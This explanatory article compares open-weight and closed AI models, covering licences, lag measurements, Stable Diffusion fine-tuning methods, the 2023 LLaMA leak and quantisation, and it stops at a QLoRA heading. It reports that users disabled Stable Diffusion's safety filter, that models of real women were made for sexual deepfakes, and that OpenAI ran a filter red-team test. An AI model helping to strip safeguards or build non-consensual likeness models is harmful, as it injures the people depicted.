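# Open-weight models against proprietary chatbots: how quickly the open ones catch up

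## What is an open-weight model, and what counts as catching up?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify. A closed or proprietary model stays on its owner's computers, and outsiders can use it only through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests and receive answers. The GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are closed, as are Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The best-known open-weight families are Meta's Llama, from the United States, and Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM and DeepSeek's models, all from China.

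Since 2022, open-weight models have repeatedly matched what closed models could do some months earlier. Estimates of the delay differ. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, but six to seven months for hacking skills in October 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

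### Weights, training and benchmarks

Suppose a program predicts the price of a house by multiplying its floor area by one number and its age by another, then adding the results. Training means adjusting those two numbers, called weights, sale by sale until the predictions come close to the real prices. A language model works on the same principle, but with text instead of houses and vastly more weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters (the usual term for weights and similar settings) and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The weights of its predecessor, Kimi K3, are a 1.56-terabyte download, according to the blog Interconnected. That is more than many laptops can store, and running the model takes far more hardware than storing it.

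Most of the cost of a language model goes into a long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The result is called a base model. It will continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but it may well follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Spain?", because it has learned only to continue text plausibly and lists of quiz questions are common in its training text.

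Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of requests with good answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. After this stage, the model answers the question about France.

Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. AI companies do it during post-training, and outsiders can do it too once they have the weights. For example, a hospital could train a finished assistant on a few thousand of its own discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the hospital's format.

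A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. If a benchmark has 1,000 school mathematics problems and a model solves 800, its score is 80%. Since a single test covers only one skill, some organisations combine many benchmarks into an index. Epoch AI's index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has its own scale.

### Degrees of openness

Outsiders can see only a closed model's inputs and outputs. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that the hidden part may include much more than a language model, such as company instructions that users never see, filters, web search and sometimes several models. A closed model's score therefore measures the whole service, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it is due to the model itself. The owner can also change the service without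 changing its name. Researchers who tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on recognising prime numbers found that scores changed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can now repeat the GPT-3.5 tests, because OpenAI has withdrawn both versions.

Downloaded weights remove these problems. Anyone with a copy can keep one version indefinitely, run it without any surrounding product and read off the probability the model gives each possible next word. They can also fine-tune it, including in ways its developer would not allow. The developer permanently gives up control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall weights after publication.

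The licence determines what people may lawfully do with the weights, and some licences carry restrictions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, quoted by Willison (2026), applies to companies that sell access to models as a service. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars in any twelve months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before making any commercial use of K3. Interconnected called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot describes K3 as "open weight" and never as "open source", for which Willison gave it credit. Such terms are hard to enforce against someone who already has the weights. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta, whose licence prohibited military use but whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

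Other developers use permissive software licences, such as MIT and Apache, which allow anyone to use, change and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek published its R1 model under the MIT licence in January 2025, but without the training data, so users cannot rebuild the model or check what went into it.

A full release, such as that of the Swiss model Apertus, adds the data and the code. A passage from the Apertus technical report, reproduced in Falk's *What would it take for AI to be open?*, lists source code, intermediate versions of the model saved during training, scripts for reconstructing the training data, and the tests its makers ran. Many releases fall in between. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, treated openness as a spectrum and placed Nvidia's Nemotron models partway along it, because Nvidia publishes much but not all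 of their training data. The European Open Source AI Index rates models on fourteen criteria, including whether the developer has published the weights of the base model as well as those of the assistant.

The term "open source" is contested. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make this possible, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

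The requirement on data caused the most argument. Some critics wanted developers to publish all training data, since otherwise nobody can fully reproduce a model or inspect it for faults. The Open Source Initiative replied in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a niche. Laws that permit training on a text often forbid passing the text on, and hospitals cannot publish their patients' records. The definition therefore requires developers to share the data they legally can, state where to get data that is public or for sale, and describe the rest in enough detail that another hospital, for example, could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.

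Volunteers who tested existing models against the definition passed Pythia (from the research collective EleutherAI), OLMo (from the American institute Ai2) and Google's T5, among others, and failed Meta's Llama 2 and Mixtral (from the French company Mistral). The Open Source Initiative does not treat these results as certificates, and the definition has not won general acceptance. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) states that it did not gain support and that the meaning of open source in AI remains unresolved. OpenUK, a British advocacy group for open technology, is not neutral here, since it was Meta's partner at the launch of Llama 2. But its observation that people have moved from "open source" to "open weight" fits Moonshot's choice of words.

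In August 2026 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's requirements and found that none provided the required information about its training data (*The state of open source AI*, 2026). That requirement comes from the 2024 definition for AI, although the ten criteria Mozilla printed beside the result come from the older definition for software. The finding covers only prominent models. In the same report, Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, praised a Swiss public consortium for releasing the weights, data and training code of a national model. Fully open models therefore exist, but the open models that compete with the best closed ones are not fully open.

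A permissive licence is much more common. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's usage figures carry a licence the Initiative has approved, though this does not mean they meet its definition of open source AI.

### GPT-3 and the first open answers

The two kinds of model began to compete after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in 2020. OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access through an API. EleutherAI, which began as a group of online volunteers, set out to build a model that anyone could download. It released GPT-J in June 2021 under the permissive Apache licence, but the model had only 6 billion parameters.

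Two much larger alternatives to GPT-3 followed in 2022. In May Meta released OPT, a series of models up to GPT-3's size. Its licence ruled out commercial use, and Meta gave the largest version only to researchers who applied for it. In July the BigScience project released BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters. More than a thousand researchers, most of them volunteers, had worked on it using a French public supercomputer. Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most open-weight models, coordinated the work. BLOOM's licence let anyone download and use it but listed forbidden uses. The Open Source Initiative's volunteers later judged that BLOOM would probably pass their test if its makers changed those terms.

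Open models matched GPT-3's parameter count in about two years, but size is only a rough guide to ability. By early 2022, OpenAI was selling versions of GPT-3 post-trained to follow instructions, while OPT and the first BLOOM were base models, so OpenAI's models were still more useful for answering questions.

### Lag and score gap

A fair comparison needs a benchmark or an index, and a measure of distance, either the score gap or the lag. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on one date. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level and an open-weight model matching it.

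The two can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, the best closed model starts at 100 points on some index, then gains one point a month during the first year and four a month during the second.

| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year one | 112 | 106 | 6 points | 6 months |
| End of year two | 160 | 148 | 12 points | 3 months |

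At the end of the first year, the open-weight model scores 106, which the closed leader passed six months earlier. A year later it scores 148, which the closed leader passed only three months earlier. The score gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed at which the closed leader improves. That speed quadrupled, so the score gap doubled even though the lag halved.

The reverse happens when progress at the top slows. Suppose the closed leader gains only one point in the third year, reaching 161, and the open-weight model reaches 160 by the end of that year. The score gap is then one point, but the lag is twelve months, because the closed leader had reached 160 a year earlier.

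Someone choosing a model today will care mostly about the score gap, which measures how much ability they give up by taking the open one. A government estimating how soon a dangerous skill will appear in a downloadable model needs to know the time lag.

The time lag and the score gap have lately moved together. Epoch AI first estimated an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 ECI points, roughly the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. For the period from January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) estimated four months and 8 points, similar to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both times, the leading closed models were gaining about two points a month. Points on different scales can't be compared, though. On 1 September 2026, Mozilla reported a gap of 5 ECI points, and a gap of 92 points between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Kimi K3 on a test of professional knowledge work that uses a chess-style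 rating.

Both measures define the frontier as the best score of any publicly available model, but AI companies also hold stronger models that they have not released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4's base model in August 2022 and released GPT-4 in March 2023. An open-weight model that matched it four months after the release would have lagged by four months on the usual count, but by eleven months counted from the end of that training. The longer figure is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI spent part of the interval on post-training and safety tests. Open-weight developers hold models back too. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month. Companies seldom disclose how long they have had a model before they release it, so outsiders cannot correct the published lags for the delay.

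## What did users do with Stable Diffusion that closed image generators did not allow?

Stable Diffusion was the first open-weight model that large numbers of people outside research ran on their own computers. It turns a written description, called a prompt, into an image. By mid-2022, two closed services, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, already did this. Their owners could refuse requests, and DALL-E 2 had filters against images of public figures.

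The start-up Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights and code on 22 August 2022. Willison wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing". According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work, with support from EleutherAI, the group behind GPT-J. The licence permitted commercial use but, like BLOOM's, listed forbidden uses, so the model was open-weight rather than open-source.

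With the weights, users trained the model to draw their own pets, faces and favourite styles. They used sketches to control a picture's pose and layout, and they shared their modified versions. Anyone could also switch off the safety filter in the public release, and some people used the model to make sexual images of real women. Days before the release, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) had warned that the model lacked DALL-E 2's protections.

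### How the model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program adds a random amount of noise to a picture and has the network predict that noise. The training error is the squared difference between the real noise and the prediction. A network that predicts well at every noise level can start from pure noise and gradually turn it into a new picture.

Doing this pixel by pixel is expensive. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, put the training of the strongest earlier models at 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. Much of that effort goes into detail that people barely notice. Their solution was to train a separate network first, which compresses pictures into a much smaller grid of numbers (the "latent" version) and can expand them again. The diffusion model then works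 only on the small grid. Stable Diffusion makes a picture in four steps:

1. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers.
2. The program fills a grid with random numbers. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the grid has 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each. That makes 16,384 numbers, against 786,432 in the picture itself.
3. The diffusion network estimates the noise in the grid, and the program removes part of it. Inside the network, each part of the grid draws on the encoded words, a mechanism called cross-attention, so "a red boat" pulls the grid towards red boats. The program usually repeats this step a few dozen times.
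4. A decoder expands the finished grid into pixels in a single pass.

Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) reported on the day of the release that the model could run on most recent consumer hardware. This was possible because the repeated denoising step handles 48 times fewer numbers than it would with pixels.

### DreamBooth: teaching the model a new subject

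No prompt is detailed enough to make an image model produce one particular dog. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) solved this by fine-tuning the model on three to five casual photos of the subject.

The user labels every photo with the same short phrase, which combines a rare word with an ordinary noun, such as "a sks dog". (Many later users chose "sks".) The word has to be rare because the model would have to unlearn the existing meaning of a common one, such as "special". A random string like "xxy5syt00" has a similar problem. The software splits text into fragments called tokens, and it may break such a string into single letters, which the model already associates with many things. Ruiz and colleagues therefore searched the model's vocabulary for short tokens that seldom occur.

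The ordinary noun lets the model use what it learned about dogs in general, such as what they look like from behind. Ruiz and colleagues tested this on five subjects, using an image-recognition network to score how closely the generated pictures resembled the real subject. The score was 0.74 with the correct noun, 0.45 with a wrong one and 0.30 with none. A backpack trained under the noun "can" sometimes came out cylindrical.

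Training on a handful of photos can damage the model in two ways. It gradually forgets other dogs, until the prompt "a dog" also produces the user's dog, a problem that Ruiz and colleagues call language drift. It may also lose variety and keep repeating the poses in the photos. To prevent this, the original model first makes about 1,000 pictures for the plain prompt "a dog". Fine-tuning then minimises an error with two parts, shown here without the factors that depend on the noise level:

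error = ‖D(noisy x, "a sks dog") − x‖² + λ ‖D(noisy y, "a dog") − y‖²

D is the clean picture the model produces from a noisy one, x is one of the user's photos, and y is one of the 1,000 pictures of other dogs. The double bars with the square mean the squared difference between two pictures, and λ sets how much the second part counts (Ruiz and colleagues used 1). The part with x is large when the model fails to restore the user's dog, so it stops the new word from producing just any dog. The part with y, called the prior-preservation loss, is large when the model's ordinary dogs differ from those it drew before, so it prevents language drift and preserves variety.

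Ruiz and colleagues tested the prior-preservation loss on 15 subjects. It lowered the similarity between the user's subject and pictures meant to show random members of the same class from 0.66 to 0.49. Variety rose only from 0.37 to 0.39, and in pictures meant to show the subject, likeness fell from 0.71 to 0.68. The extra loss therefore did much more to keep the word "dog" from coming to mean the user's own dog than to vary the pictures.

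A team mostly from Google developed DreamBooth on Imagen, an image model that Google kept closed. Outside programmers adapted the method to Stable Diffusion within weeks. In the published paper, likeness to the subject was 0.70 with Imagen and 0.67 with Stable Diffusion, while real photos of the same subject scored 0.77 when compared with each other. The two models followed prompts equally well. Fine-tuning took about five minutes on one data-centre graphics processor.

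Ruiz and colleagues also ran a user study comparing DreamBooth with a rival method, textual inversion, both running on Stable Diffusion. They showed 72 people real photos of a subject beside one picture from each method, and asked which picture better reproduced the subject. Each person answered 25 questions, three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. DreamBooth won 68% of the comparisons and textual inversion 22%, with 10% undecided. When the question was which picture better matched the prompt, DreamBooth won 81% to 12%.

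The margin is large, but the inventors of one method ran the comparison. The test set had 21 objects and 9 pets, so it does not show how well DreamBooth reproduces human faces, which soon became a common use. Ruiz and colleagues also reported failures. A backpack changed colour with its background, and prompts that resembled the original photos sometimes produced near-copies of them.

### Textual inversion, ControlNet and LoRA

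*An Image is Worth One Word* (2022), by Rinon Gal and colleagues, introduced textual inversion, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The program searches for a new vocabulary entry, a list of numbers that makes the model reproduce the user's photos when the entry is used in a prompt. The resulting file is tiny, but the method can only produce things the model can already draw. It requires access to the model's internals, so Gal and colleagues used the largest text-to-image model then publicly available, a predecessor of Stable Diffusion.

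ControlNet lets users control an image's layout. In *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023) locked Stable Diffusion's original weights and trained an added network on pictures paired with guides, such as outlines, depth maps or human poses. A user can supply a pose and a prompt, and the model draws a chef or an astronaut in that position. Training worked both with fewer than 50,000 examples and with more than a million.

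Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) made altered models small enough to share easily. The original DreamBooth method changes weights throughout the model, so each new subject requires another full copy, which is several gigabytes for Stable Diffusion. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe in *LoRA* how they had already faced this problem with language models at Microsoft.

The weights in one layer of a model form a table, W. Fine-tuning normally adds a table of changes of the same size. LoRA leaves W frozen and builds the changes by multiplying two thin tables, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. The width of the thin tables is the rank. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, and each change is a number from the column times a number from the row. Take a column of 1, 2, 3 and a row of 4, 0, 5:

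| | 4 | 0 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 15 |

For a table with three rows and three columns, LoRA at rank 1 uses six numbers to determine nine changes. The reduction grows with the size of the table. A layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, LoRA's two smaller tables, B and A, have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers each, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or 256 times fewer.

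However, LoRA cannot make every possible change. In the small table above, each row has to be a multiple of 4, 0, 5. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task seldom needs more than such simple changes, and their results support the guess. On a set of standard language tests, a model with 355 million weights averaged 88.9 after full fine-tuning and 89.0 after LoRA, which trained 0.8 million numbers.

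B starts at zero, so the model behaves as before when training begins. After training, the user can add BA into W and run the model at its normal speed, or subtract it and add the BA from another version. Hu and colleagues calculated that for GPT-3, LoRA cut the file for one adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions would take 354 gigabytes, including the original model, instead of 35 terabytes.

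By early 2023, outside developers were using LoRA with DreamBooth's training method on Stable Diffusion. A LoRA file modifies a model's weights and is useless without them. Anyone can make one for an open-weight model, but customers of a closed service can do so only if the owner offers the option. A leaked May 2023 memo by a Google employee cited Stable Diffusion as a precedent for what was happening to language models.

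### Model-sharing sites and sexual images of real people

Users publish their altered models on sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for image models that launched in November 2022. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and of FLUX, a newer model family, on the two sites, excluding copies and variants with few downloads. The 10,191 from Civitai, all of them LoRA files, had been downloaded 12.4 million times in total. Judging by their names and descriptions, about 14% of the 15,349 were made to depict an identifiable person.

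A wider search of Civitai for models with the tag "Celebrity" found 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. Four in five were LoRA files. Of the roughly 2,080 models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues found in the two families, 96% depicted women. Not all of the women were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Some creators reported using only 20 photos, and a tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. One user had uploaded 975 models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one.

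These figures count only public tools. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not measure how many abusive pictures people made. Creators tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". The tags probably understate how many models were intended for sexual pictures, because Civitai already banned suggestive pictures of real people and an explicit label would have drawn attention. The ban applied to pictures on the site, so a creator could still publish a model able to make such pictures if its example pictures were not suggestive.

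As early as 2023, *Moderating Model Marketplaces* pointed out that a user could combine a model of a real person with one tuned for pornography. It also warned that an abusive former partner with enough photos could make a model of a private individual.

Civitai has since banned all deepfakes of real people. Users then moved about 5,000 models for making them to Hugging Face, according to investigations cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). Hugging Face also forbids sexual material made without consent, but it relies partly on users to report it. Neither site can delete copies that people have already downloaded.

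The owner of a closed service can check every request, while a person running Stable Diffusion at home faces no filter unless they choose to keep one. OpenAI's safety report *ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes an automated test with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The stronger of the two models tested, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, returned a harmless picture for 77.0% of them. The filters blocked another 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. OpenAI designed and ran this test, so the results may not carry over to the methods that determined users find.

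### Did open image models catch up?

Several organisations rank image models by votes. Voters see two pictures made from the same prompt, without knowing which models made them, and pick the better one. The organisers turn the results into chess-style ratings. In 2024, *Image Generators in the Arena* described an early ranking of this kind, led by Midjourney v6 with 1,176 points. The open-weight Playground v2.5 was fourth, just behind OpenAI's DALL-E 3 HD, and cost about a sixteenth as much per image.

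Ratings from different years are not comparable because the organisers rescale them. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* avoids this problem by rating 165 models, released between 2022 and September 2026, on one current scale. The table uses those ratings to compare the best closed model and the best open-weight model available at each of six dates.

| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Score gap |
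|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | DALL-E 3 (776) | Stable Diffusion XL (677) | 99 |
| August 2024 | FLUX.1 pro (890) | FLUX.1 dev (841) | 49 |
| April 2025 | GPT Image 1 (1,010) | Infinity 8B (874) | 136 |
| November 2025 | Nano Banana Pro (1,100) | FLUX.2 dev (1,000) | 100 |
| April 2026 | GPT Image 2 (1,171) | FLUX.2 dev (1,000) | 171 |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (1,195) | Qwen-Image-2.1 (1,035) | 160 |

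Open models improved from 455 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022 to 1,035, but the closed leaders improved too. The gap was narrowest in August 2024 and has since roughly tripled. Under the usual rating formula, a lead of 49 points means winning 57% of direct comparisons, and a lead of 160 points means about 72%. The figure for 2023 may be too small, because the list has no version of Midjourney from before December 2023.

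Black Forest Labs, whose team had worked on latent diffusion and Stable Diffusion, launched in August 2024 with the FLUX.1 family, which included both of that month's leading image models. It published the weights of the dev version and sold access to the stronger pro version, so the small gap between them reflected how much one developer chose to hold back. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 then greatly advanced the frontier in April 2025.

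The lag between closed image generators and open ones has varied a good deal. Playground v2.5 equalled DALL-E 3 after five months, but it took fourteen months for an open model, ByteDance's Infinity 8B, to equal Midjourney v6. In September 2026, Qwen-Image-2.1 was about ten months behind, because the first closed model to rate above its 1,035 points was Google's Nano Banana Pro, in November 2025. That is more than twice the average lag of four months that Epoch AI found for language models.

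An open model briefly led another ranking. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, released the weights of HunyuanImage 3.0 in September 2025, and the model then took first place in LMArena's text-to-image ranking, according to *HunyuanImage 3.0 uses reinforcement learning and thinking tokens to better understand prompts*. By 16 December it was eighth, 112 points behind an OpenAI model, according to LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025). Artificial Analysis' voters never ranked it first, and they rate it 84 points below Seedream 4.0, a closed model released the same month. Leading one site's ranking is therefore weak evidence that open models have caught up.

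In April 2026, Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) reported that GPT Image 2 led the same ranking by more than 240 points, the largest lead in its history. Rivals, most of them closed, have since reduced that lead. Qwen-Image-2.1, the best open model, was not among the top fifteen models for artistic images that Arena (2026), formerly LMArena, listed on 29 November.

Arena gives Qwen-Image-2.1 "86% of the frontier score", which makes it sound closer to the leader than it is. If that figure is its rating divided by the leader's, Qwen-Image-2.1 has about 1,220 points against 1,422 and would lose roughly three out of four direct comparisons. The percentage has no fixed meaning, since adding 1,000 points to every rating would raise it to about 92% without changing any predicted vote.

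Developers' own tests tend to give more favorable results. When Alibaba released Qwen-Image-2.1 in September 2026, it said the model beat Google's Nano Banana 2.0 on an internal benchmark, as Martindale (2026) reported in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*. Voters on Artificial Analysis put Google's model 89 points ahead. Alibaba did achieve quality at a small size, though. Qwen-Image-2.1 has only 7 billion parameters and makes a picture in under 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card from 2020.

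Alibaba also keeps its best image models closed. Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, launched in July 2026, rates 53 points above the open model Alibaba released two months later. Alibaba's licences have also become more restrictive. VentureBeat's *Open source Qwen-Image-2512 launches to compete with Google's Nano Banana Pro* reported that Qwen-Image-2512 was published in December 2025 under the permissive Apache licence, but Alibaba's Qwen team released the Turbo version of Qwen-Image-2.1 under a research licence.

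### Picture quality and control

Blind votes measure which of two pictures people prefer, not whether a user can teach the model a new character, fix a pose or run it offline. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has the lowest rating of all 165 models on Artificial Analysis' list, 386 points below FLUX.1 dev. Yet Hawkins and colleagues found that it had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, compared with 1.1 million for FLUX.1 dev. Downloads are not a count of users, but something other than picture quality must have kept the older model in demand. One likely reason is the large stock of LoRA files that people had already made for it, though it also runs on cheaper hardware.

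Closed services now offer some of this control. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* that OpenAI's latest image models accept reference photos and that OpenAI describes them as better at preserving the subjects. A user who wants their dog in a new scene can therefore upload a few photos without the fine-tuning that DreamBooth required. However, the company still decides which requests to refuse, and the user doesn't get a model to keep, alter or share.

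Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced an open-weight model with 5.6 billion parameters, including a base version meant for fine-tuning. The model accepts up to ten reference images and lets users draw boxes to show where objects should go. Some configurations need only 8 gigabytes of video memory, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). Black Forest Labs ranks Klein first among open-weight models, but only on its internal tests.

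Black Forest Labs offers its stronger model through an API (*Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 2026). Companies can also pay for a licence to FLUX weights, fine-tune them on their own products or visual style, and run the result on their own machines. This gives them much of the customisation that Stable Diffusion's users had in 2022, but they need the developer's agreement first.

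## What happened in the weeks after Meta's LLaMA leaked?

On 24 February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Meta announced LLaMA, four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. All were base models with no post-training. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the licence allowed only non-commercial research, and the company decided case by case who would receive the weights.

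LLaMA's weights leaked a week after Meta released the model. Over the next six weeks, outsiders ran it on laptops and phones and turned it into chat assistants, often for a few hundred dollars or less. Their speed convinced one Google engineer that neither Google nor OpenAI could keep its lead. He argued this in a memo that became public on 4 May.

### Smaller models, trained for longer

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's sister company, found that a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets the best results from a fairly small model trained on a lot of text. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, argued that it can make sense to keep training a small model long after a larger one would have been the better use of the compute. A developer trains a model once but pays to run it every time somebody uses it, and small models are cheaper to run. DeepMind had recommended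 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters, but Meta's 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion.

The main result was that LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks. On the seven common-sense tests for which Touvron and colleagues give GPT-3's scores, LLaMA-13B did better on five, mostly by a few points. But GPT-3 was almost three years old by then, and ChatGPT was already far more useful. LLaMA-13B had matched the kind of model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, rather than ChatGPT itself.

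The largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, still did much better than the 7-billion-parameter version, solving 51% of a set of school mathematics problems compared with 11%. Training the largest model took about 21 days on 2,048 data-centre graphics processors.

### The leak

On 3 March somebody posted on the anonymous message board 4chan a torrent for LLaMA, a link for downloading its files from other users' computers. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that an engineer, Matthew Di Ferrante, compared the files with the official ones and found they matched.

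Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts online as shawwn, said in an interview that the person behind the torrent had accidentally included the private download link Meta had sent them. Presser shared the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. He decided to replace it, and about 90 minutes later he had copied all the files to a storage service with free downloads. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies but did not end its policy of sharing models with researchers.

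Many early users thought LLaMA was poor. Presser blamed the sample program that Meta supplied, which did nothing to stop the model repeating itself and chose words too randomly. After he changed these settings, he thought the output was close to GPT-3's. He expected that within two years at most, someone would train such a model with human feedback, as OpenAI had done for ChatGPT.

After the leak, security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a lot of personalised spam and phishing. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that people had long forecast a wave of malicious use, but nobody had documented one. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI worried that companies would be less willing to share models if recipients broke the terms.

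### Quantisation: fitting the model on a laptop

A computer normally stores each weight of a language model in 16 bits, or two bytes. LLaMA-13B therefore needs 13 billion × 2 bytes = 26 gigabytes of memory, more than most laptops have. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the program has to round the weights.

It first finds the largest weight in a group, ignoring signs, and chooses a scale that turns this weight into 7. It then multiplies every weight by the scale and rounds to a whole number between −7 and 7. To use the model, it divides by the scale again. In this example the largest weight is 0.70, so the scale is 10:

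| Original weight | After scaling | Stored number | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.00 |

One unusually large weight can make the rounding too coarse for the rest of its group. If the group also contained a weight of 7.0, the scale would be 1, and the last three weights in the table would all become zero. Programs therefore divide the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale.

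At 4 bits, 13 billion weights take 6.5 gigabytes. The scales take extra room: a 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, or about 0.8 gigabytes. In Willison's *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, the 13-billion model's files shrank from 24 gigabytes to 7.6. (His computer counted in slightly larger gigabytes, which is why the first figure is not 26.)

Willison was using llama.cpp, a program the Bulgarian developer Georgi Gerganov released on 10 March with a note that he had "hacked" it together in an evening. It ran quantised LLaMA models on an ordinary MacBook without a separate graphics card. Willison (2023) recounted in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that other people had the 7-billion-parameter model working on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, by 12 March and on a Pixel 6 phone by 13 March. The phone needed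 26 seconds per token, so a 100-word answer would have taken almost an hour. The Google memo, written some weeks later, reported five tokens per second on the same phone, which would cut the wait to under half a minute.

Willison's tests also show a limitation of base models. LLaMA-7B correctly continued "The first man on the moon was" with Neil Armstrong's name and age. But when he asked for punning names for a coffee shop run by otters, it listed animal cafés such as "The Owl and the Pussycat Café", and none of the names mentioned otters or contained a pun.

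### Chat assistants for a few hundred dollars

Outsiders quickly did the post-training that LLaMA lacked. The table follows a timeline in the Google memo that Patel and Ahmad (2023) published in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, except for Vicuna's date, which the memo gave as 19 March, eleven days before the model was announced.

| Date in 2023 | Project | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Alpaca, from Stanford | Fine-tuned LLaMA on requests paired with answers |
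| 25 March | GPT4All, from the company Nomic | A $100 chat model, and one place to get several others |
| 28 March | Cerebras-GPT, from a chip maker | New models trained from scratch, free of Meta's licence |
| 30 March | Vicuna, from several universities | Fine-tuned LLaMA-13B for $300 on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online |
| 3 April | Koala, from Berkeley | A $100 chat model that people compared directly with ChatGPT |
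| 15 April | Open Assistant, from volunteers | A public dataset of human feedback and a model trained on it |

Soon after Alpaca appeared, the programmer Eric Wang reproduced its training with LoRA, which keeps a model's weights frozen and trains a small set of changes to them. The training took a few hours on one gaming graphics card. LoRA also helped with the licence, because people could share the file of changes without redistributing Meta's weights. Open Assistant's model arrived less than six weeks after Presser predicted that outsiders might need up to two years to train a model with human feedback.

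### QLoRA: fine-tuning a quantised model

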